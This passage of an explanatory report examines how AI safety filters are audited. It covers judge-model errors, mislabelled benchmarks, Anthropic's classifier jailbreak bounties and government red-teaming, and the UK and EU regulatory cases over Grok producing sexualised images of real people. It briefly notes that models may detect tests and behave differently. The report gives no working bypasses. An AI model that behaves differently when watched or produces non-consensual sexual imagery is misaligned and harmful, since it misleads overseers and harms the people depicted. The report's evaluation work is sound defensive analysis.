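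The accuracy of language models used as judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. A judge that passes a test on violent content still needs a separate test on financial advice before a financial regulator relies on it.

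A small error rate becomes serious when a tester tries the same request many times and counts it as a success if the judge rates any answer harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this as a way that attacks can accumulate false positives. If a judge wrongly rates 2% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A person should therefore read the answer the judge rated harmful before anyone reports that a filter has failed.

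### Wrong labels in the test set

HaloGuard is the multilingual classifier that flagged most harmless Hindi prompts. Its developers also reviewed 1,420 cases from seven English benchmarks in which the classifier disagreed with the benchmark's label. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the label was wrong in 51.5% of them, the classifier was wrong in 45.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. The table gives the error rates before and after the developers corrected the labels.

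| Model | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (0.8 billion parameters) | 9.5% → 3.1% | 4.3% → 3.2% | 90.9 → 95.3 |
| Larger (4 billion) | 9.6% → 3.4% | 3.5% → 2.6% | 92.1 → 95.9 |

Nearly all the wrong labels were on apparent misses. The developers judged that 77% of the reviewed misses were harmless prompts that the benchmark had labelled harmful, such as a request for a joke about men or a plan for world domination. Only 3% of the reviewed false alarms had wrong labels. The false positive rate still fell, mainly because the corrections added prompts to the harmless group.

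Some of those benchmark labels are clearly absurd, but the corrected scores probably make the classifier look better than it is. The developers judged disputed labels by their own written rules, which they had also used to generate the training data, so they were likely to agree often with a classifier that had learned those rules. The paper also gives inconsistent uncorrected rates for the larger model, with 7.7% and 4.7% in one table and 9.6% and 3.5% in another.

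A bigger problem is that the developers reviewed only the prompts where the classifier disagreed with the benchmark's label. If a benchmark labels a harmless joke as harmful and the classifier flags it, nobody checks the label. Suppose a classifier misses 95 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and flags 43 of 1,000 labelled harmless. Moving 77% of the misses to the harmless group lowers the false positive rate from 4.3% to 4.0%. But if 5% of the 905 prompts it correctly flagged according to the benchmark were also harmless, the true rate would be about 8%.

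The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they counted ambiguous and unreviewed failures as errors. But that doesn't make up for not checking the cases where the classifier agreed with the original label. An outside reviewer should include a random sample of those cases, and the people who relabel the prompts shouldn't see the classifier's verdicts.

### Testing the wrong product

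Harnesses usually connect to a company's developer interface, or API, because software can send thousands of prompts that way. The public mostly uses a website or an app, which may have different filters, hidden instructions or search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a dispute over this difference. In a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including about a third of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The non-profit said it got similar results on the web.

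Companies made the same objection in 2024. When reporters tested election answers through developer interfaces, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless", according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The reporters acknowledged that chatbots might answer differently, but said that developers build apps on these interfaces, so voters may get the same answers without knowing their source. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic had told them its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first.

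Tests run through a developer interface may not show how a company's chatbot behaves. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches this conclusion about benchmark scores. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health questions, cites studies that found ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer interface chose different sources and handled conspiratorial conversations differently. It adds that researchers can imitate only some of a chatbot's settings, partly because companies don't document them all. But companies also make it difficult to test the chatbots directly. AlgorithmWatch used developer interfaces to study Google's and OpenAI's models because technical restrictions kept it from collecting the chatbots' answers automatically.

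A tester can settle the question for a particular product by copying some of the prompts into the website by hand. Telling an error rate of 33% from one of 20% takes about 180 questions on each interface (by the sample-size formula for comparing two groups), so a quick spot check isn't enough. At two minutes a question, the 180 on the website would take six hours.

Artificial details in a test are also a problem because, according to Anthropic, models can often tell from them that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Petri's newest version has an add-on, Dish, that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Outsiders may have to ask the company for those instructions and that software.

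### Checks that need no retraining

A harness user can catch many of these errors with a few extra runs. The easiest check is to include harmless requests as controls. Zhang and colleagues tested three filters on harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and ordinary harmless requests. Each cell gives the number blocked out of 100.

| Filter and form of the request | Harmful | Harmless but suspicious | Ordinary harmless |
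|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, image | 99 | 81 | 11 |
| WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, image | 0 | 0 | 0 |

WildGuard blocked every harmful request, but it also blocked most of the harmless ones that looked suspicious. The row of zeros appears because these two filters read only text, so they received nothing to judge when the request was in an image. An outsider who sees such a row for a closed product should suspect the same cause, but would need the company to confirm it.

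A no-filter baseline shows how many harmful answers the filter prevents. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain-text requests when placed in front of either InternVL3 or Pixtral. Without it, InternVL3 gave 5 harmful answers and Pixtral gave 45, so the filter prevented nine times as many harmful answers with Pixtral.

Baseline runs without the added filter have to use exactly the same inputs as the filtered runs. Adding an irrelevant image, with no added filter, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 63%. A tester who used images only in the filtered runs would blame the filter for that increase. A hosted model may also have its own filter that the tester can't switch off. Anthropic's filter returned empty answers to at least 82% of one kind of disguised request, which left almost nothing for an added defence to improve.

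Running the same prompts with and without the filter also makes the comparison more sensitive, because the tester can ignore every prompt whose result didn't change. Suppose 20 prompts get a harmful answer only without the filter and 4 get one only with it. If the filter had no effect, each of these 24 prompts would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues used throughout.

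Blind human review of a random sample makes it possible to correct for the judge's mistakes. The reviewers estimate the share of harmful answers it catches, c, and the share of harmless answers it wrongly rates harmful, f. If the judge rates a share r of all answers harmful, the corrected share is

(r − f) / (c − f).

Suppose the judge rates 70% of harmful answers (c) and 5% of harmless answers (f) as harmful. If it rates 20% of all answers harmful without the filter and 8% with it, the corrected shares are about 23% and 5%. The filter's benefit is then about 18 percentage points instead of 12. The judge may make different mistakes on the two sets of answers, so the reviewers should sample both.

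Repeating a test shows how much of its result is due to chance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' repeats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of harmful answers moved by only 2 percentage points, but the verdict changed on 28 of 100 prompts, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. A regulator can therefore trust an overall rate more than any single failure, unless the failure recurs. Repeating a test is usually cheap. Running 100 prompts cost about $2.20 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model in the study. AISI offers a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

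Testers can repeat a test only while the model is available. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rerun their ECSO tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash with the plain request left out, because Google had retired the model.

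## Adversarial testing with access granted by the lab

Testing a filter on random requests measures how well it does on average, but an attacker needs only one request that gets through. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, testers act as attackers to find out how hard it is to get a harmful request past the filter. Labs sometimes give testers access to unreleased versions of their systems, internal documents and tools. Testers can then learn more than they could from queries alone, but the lab decides who gets access, for how long, and often what they may publish.

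### Reading a success and a failure

One verified bypass proves that the tested version has a weakness, but a failed search only gives a rough idea of how hard a bypass is to find. Suppose testers spend 1,700 hours without finding one, and each hour has the same small chance of success. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule for random samples, they can say with 95% confidence that people like them would need more than a third of that time on average, or about 570 hours. The figure doesn't apply to people with more skill, better software or a stronger motive. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because attackers learn from their failures and from each other.

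The result also depends on what counts as success. Getting an answer to one dangerous question is usually easier than finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic's tests focus on universal jailbreaks because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for every step of a project.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

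Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the company's filter against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The engineers first write a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden classes of content. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes sample prompts and answers for every class. The engineers vary these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the result. They add a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. If a new kind of attack appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

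The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026 works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, the same kind of simple formula that Sandoval and Topcu used to predict a classifier's mistakes. It reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes, which costs almost nothing because Claude has to compute them anyway. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a separate classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system calculates

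z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is a stage's output before the sigmoid turns it into a score. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

This design makes auditing harder. The probe only works with the activations of the model it was trained on, so Anthropic can't give auditors the first stage as a separate product. Auditors have to test the whole system or get white-box access to Claude. When Anthropic replaces Claude, it needs a new probe, so someone has to repeat the tests.

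### The bounty tests

In Anthropic's first large test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The company then built a version that refused less often. It tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance.

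In February 2025 Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

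All four finished in the last two days of the test, so anyone who had stopped it after five days would have reported a perfect defence. If each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. The participants were probably getting better, but there are other explanations for the late finishes. The questions came in levels, which delayed the first finish, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

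Two features of the public test made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. However, a state weapons programme could spend far more than the top prize of $20,000.

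The grader was a language model and made mistakes. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and regraded the two participants who had stalled at the last question.

### Has the filter become stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four designs. They call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

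| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The researchers conclude that the newest design is the most robust. The trend supports this, but the counts are too small to confirm it. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the newest design, so its true rate could be between about 0.1 and 28 per million, a range that includes the oldest design's rate. If the two designs were equally robust, a result this good for the newest would occur about 15% of the time. The questions, the prizes and the Claude model behind the filter also changed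 between some of the tests.

The researchers also point out that testers took longest to find a first high-risk vulnerability in the newest design, at 30 hours. This comparison is unfair to the older designs because the shortest of 13 search times will usually be shorter than a single search time, even if the filters are equally good.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it looks, because the 0.38% Anthropic gives for its previous generation comes from the 2025 sample. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the newest design cut refusals by about a third. The two designs in between refused even less.

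In about 1,700 hours of work, nobody in the bounty found a strategy that got all eight questions past the newest design with half the usual detail in the answers. Whether this means "no universal jailbreak" depends on the definition. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, and the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight.

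When one group of testers fails to find a universal jailbreak, another may still find one. According to another footnote, the bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage design that had no probe, and none of their strategies got full answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

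A bypass can also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam under two kinds of attack that the older filter was vulnerable to. Its score fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other, so an answer obtained this way may be much less useful than an unprotected model's. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

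Anthropic still pays for universal jailbreaks of its deployed classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a guide for participants, the programme also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attempts. Detection matters because a filter that fails after 30 hours may be good enough if the lab closes the attacker's account after two. An outsider who sees only the final answers can't measure how well the monitoring works.

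### What two governments' testers received

AISI, the British institute behind the Inspect framework, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the work began with consultations and grew over a year into access at various stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the testers had access to early safeguards, non-public configurations, internal security information and classifier data. The configurations ranged from an unprotected Claude to a fully protected one.

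Each of these saves work. Testers with an unprotected model can judge how useful a bypass is by comparing its output with the full answer. They can use the classifiers' scores to see whether a failed attempt came close and decide what to try next. And the lab can change an early version more easily than a product with millions of users.

The testers found several kinds of weakness, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched some of them individually. It responded to the universal jailbreak by restructuring the safeguards to address the whole class of attacks.

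OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave AISI access to prototype safeguards, models without guardrails, and the written reasoning of an internal safety monitor. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI fixed the product, changed how it enforces its policies, or trained its classifiers further. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that together could let an attacker take over a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

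The institutes broadly confirm this account. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, refers to concrete security improvements. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity tests with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Readers still can't check that the repairs work, because they would need the original attacks, which neither the institutes nor the companies can safely publish.

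Search times are safer to publish. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Two models are a small sample, and seven hours is still less than a working day. But the comparison is more informative than a pass or a fail, and it probably understates the improvement in safeguards if AISI's testers became more skilled between the two tests.

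The difference between the seven hours and the 1,700 hours of Anthropic's bounty doesn't measure how much stronger one filter is than the other, because the testers had different skills and access and were attacking different systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing. AISI had cooperated with the company for two years but had no right to see the model. eWeek observes that AISI could still find problems later, but it missed the period when Anthropic could most easily change the safeguards.

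### A classifier built with nuclear secrets nearby

Anthropic's engineers don't know everything that would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the experts who do can't tell them because the information is classified. In 2025, experts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, worked around this by giving the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or history. They wrote the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic turned it into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it, and NNSA's experts checked how the classifier labeled them. NNSA didn't have to share its classified data, and Anthropic didn't have to share its users' conversations.

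In preliminary tests the classifier was 96% accurate. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. If all three figures describe the same test, about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would contain about 75 harmless prompts, and flagging none of them is compatible with a true false positive rate of 4%. Real traffic consists almost entirely of harmless conversations, so that rate would produce many false alarms. The test prompts also came from the same list of indicators as the classifier, so the tests couldn't reveal dangers missing from the list.

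Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it has since deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic, where early data suggest it performs well. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

NNSA could judge whether the classifier's verdicts were right without retraining anything, and Anthropic could improve the classifier without learning why a particular phrase was dangerous. A health ministry or a police force could fill NNSA's role in its own area of expertise. But a university researcher without security clearance can't tell whether the indicators are the right ones, so this method improves the filter without giving the public a better way to check it.

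### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, now works inside Anthropic's offices. Anthropic announced this "employee-like access" on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks and company equipment, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

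This is a clear improvement on earlier terms. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

METR's first project inside Anthropic began before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and included about 15 interviews. The project was about the speed of Anthropic's research, not about its classifiers, but it is the best evidence so far of how the terms work in practice.

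METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post. That is broader than the categories in the October announcement, so later reports may have less redacted.

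METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company might well have suppressed that finding if it had the power to.

A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the report without redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material did not justify keeping it from a committee that would treat it as confidential,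 and asked for a copy by December 11.

### Access by consent

Labs withhold details for two reasons, both of which Anthropic mentioned in its October announcement. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strong for a safety classifier, because a description of a working bypass is useful to attackers until the lab fixes it, and perhaps afterwards if other labs' filters share the weakness. The commercial reason is weaker, and Byrne's proposal of confidential disclosure would address much of it. An auditor should therefore ask which reason applies to each redaction.

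The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the arrangement is a sham because METR has too few people (about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic), its staff are too close socially to those of the labs, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its evaluations, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges counts as a kind of income.

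Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms and METR publicly contradicted the company. That disagreement counts against the claim that METR can't be independent at all. Gyges also offers no evidence for the accusation that Anthropic is sabotaging oversight, and free model use is less like a salary than Gyges suggests, since METR uses it for the evaluations. Gyges's point about consent is much harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. An evaluator who knows that a harsh report could keep it from being invited back has a reason to soften the report, even if nobody makes a threat.

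Anthropic's conditions for an independent evaluator include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who uses the company's equipment and models depends on it at least for that project. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 ways for governments to help fund such evaluators, give them access and keep them independent.

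Testers don't need a lab's permission to evaluate open-weight models. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models as having had no company involvement, and an audit of Llama Guard or HaloGuard wouldn't need any either. But someone who downloads a classifier can't examine the logs, thresholds and monitoring that surround it in a real product. An evaluator inside a lab is best placed to see these. An embedded team like METR's would be particularly well placed to look for harm that the classifier misses. With permission to read a sample of the exchanges the classifier passed, the team could estimate its miss rate, which no outsider can do.

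A lab can let such a team report much about a classifier without helping attackers. The team could publish which version it tested, what access it had, the number of testers and hours, how it defined success, how many bypasses it found and how long each took, and whether the same people tried again after the lab repaired the classifier. If Anthropic redacted these details, readers would have to take its word and METR's that the filter works.

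## The Grok image filter and the powers of regulators

METR works inside Anthropic with the company's consent, but a regulator can demand answers from a company that doesn't want to give them. Two regulators have been doing this since January 2026 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. They want to know why Grok's safeguards let users make sexualised images of real people.

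### The first weeks

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok edit a photo of someone to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Many of the results appeared on X, where outsiders could count them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

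Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain what it was doing to protect users. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced restrictions that blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts and added limits in unspecified places "where such content is illegal", according to *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Independent.

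Ofcom called the measures welcome but kept its investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and on 26 January it announced its own investigation. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general ordered X and Grok to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent.

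### What nine reporters could show

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in Britain and the United States, tested the restrictions. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, so the test had no real victims. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not full nudity or explicit sex acts, and invented stories in which the person in the photo had not consented.

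Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 had said the images would be used to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which produced no images. The requests were evidently not borderline by those companies' standards, and refusing them was technically possible. But Reuters didn't report testing any harmless edits as controls, so the comparison doesn't show that the other companies' filters are accurate.

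The reporters got images from 74 prompts, which proved that Grok's safeguards could still fail after the announcement. But the 82% figure doesn't estimate how often Grok produced images for such requests in general, because nine people wrote the prompts and some were follow-ups in the same conversation. Only the companies' logs could show whether these prompts resemble what other users ask for.

Reuters couldn't determine why the rate fell between the two batches. If nothing had changed and the prompts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance at least one time in ten. Reliably detecting a real fall from 82% to 67% takes about 140 prompts in each batch, by the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. A real improvement would have been hard to interpret too, because Reuters had asked the companies for comment five days before the second batch. The companies didn't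 say whether they had changed anything in between. xAI sent a stock reply accusing the media of lying.

The test also couldn't show in which countries the safeguards worked, because X didn't say where its extra limits applied and the published counts combine the two countries. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in January. But Ofcom (2026) notes that creating one, or asking for its creation, became a crime only on 6 February, after both batches. So if a British reporter got an image in January, X's limit on illegal content may not yet have applied to creating it. Checking that limit would require running the same prompts from accounts in several countries and getting a list from X of the countries it covers.

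The reporters also could not tell which part of the system had failed. In 24 cases Grok produced no sexualised image of the person, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or produced an image of someone else. X's announced block covered public posts, and Reuters found that the flood of images from Grok's public account had stopped. If X's policy still allowed such images in private chats, a classifier that passed them was working as intended and the policy was at fault.

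### Ofcom's case

The February statement also explains that British law covers little of what Grok does. The Online Safety Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when a chatbot falls under the act, the act generally covers an image made without searching the internet only if the image is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it.

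Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where users shared Grok's images, but not the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. It was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. The same classifier could thus help meet a legal duty on X but fall outside that duty on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

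Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a wider remit in this case because the images use personal data. In February it began investigating X and xAI, including whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

Ofcom also ran its own tests. According to its *Transparency notice* (2023, updated several times since), its researchers were to study X and Grok on X in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the announcement to 17 February, so X knew roughly when to expect a test. If X could also identify the accounts, it could have treated them differently, as Meta reportedly did with Japanese regulators' searches. For later checks on how several platforms handle illegal content, Ofcom planned to use accounts that can't be traced to it where necessary.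 This is a better design, and any regulator testing a live filter should use it.

On 14 October Ofcom published *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), gives the details. Ofcom had found that under certain conditions, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could still see pornography that should have been age-gated. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child protection part of the case, without deciding whether X had broken the law, and narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

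The investigation remains open. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

The age-gate repair shows that a regulator can get a fault corrected without seeing a model's weights or imposing a fine. But the repair was probably easy because X had to apply an existing age restriction consistently, whereas a filter for intimate images has to determine whether a picture is sexual, whether it shows a real person and whether that person consented. Ofcom also says the age-gate fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case.

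Ofcom's separate agreement with X shows the danger of choosing the wrong target. In May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content. X's first quarterly report showed that it had met its targets for reviewing users' reports quickly, but Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled the content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A company can review every report on time and still make wrong decisions, so a regulator that negotiates targets for a filter should include error rates, measured on a sample the company didn't choose.

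### The European Commission's case

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed Grok.

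If the Commission accepts this argument, platforms will find it harder to leave an AI system and its filters out of their reports. The Commission could also use evidence that no query test would reveal. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Such a small team would help explain why nobody fixed the filter sooner, though it doesn't prove that the filter was bad.

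As of 3 December, the Commission had still not decided the case. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the Commission's decision to open proceedings also took enforcement of the suspected breaches away from national regulators in the EU. The law firm also describes an earlier DSA case, in which the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. One of the breaches concerned researchers' access to public data, which outsiders need to count harmful posts. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, more than seven months after the fine.

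### What the laws reach

Someone auditing a filter needs to know whether a law covers the filter or only the model behind it, and whether the regulator can force the lab to fix the filter.

| Law | Does it reach a filter? | How can a regulator press for a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, on a regulated service | Order specific steps, fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, or ask a court to block the service |
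| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, on a very large platform | Find a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | When a developer uses it to reduce a general-purpose model's systemic risks | Request corrective measures |
| EU AI Act, ban on nudification | Yes, if the system could foreseeably make such images | Fine the provider up to €35 million |
| California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI | When it is part of a developer's plan for severe risks | Mainly penalise failures to disclose, report or follow the plan |

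### Powers in the European Union

Article 69 of the DSA lets the Commission's inspectors enter a platform's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms. The Commission could use a random sample of logged image requests to estimate the miss rate, which Reuters couldn't do. Approved researchers can also request non-public data under Article 40 to study risks to the EU. In principle, a university team could ask for records of what a filter blocked and passed, though the platform can object that releasing them would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

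A DSA case can also lead to demands about detection. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) calls for effective measures to detect scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, better training for human reviewers and checks on advertisers' identities. It doesn't set the share of scams Meta has to catch, so Meta and the Commission can disagree about whether a new filter is good enough even if they agree on its error rates.

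The process is also slow. The Commission opened the Meta case in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026. If the Grok case took as long, its preliminary findings would come in the second half of 2028. By then, xAI would probably have replaced both the model and the filter.

The AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. As Martino Lena (2026) summarises them in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the office can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. For an evaluation, it can ask for access to a model through a developer interface or other technical means, including its source code, which is much more access than Reuters had.

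These articles are about models, so they apply to filters only indirectly. The EU's code of practice treats filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one way to reduce systemic risks, and the office can ask for evidence that a developer's filter does so. But the four risks it singles out are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and sexualised images of private individuals don't fit well under any of them. An evaluation through a developer interface could also miss the filters on a public website. Testers of election answers have already run into this problem.

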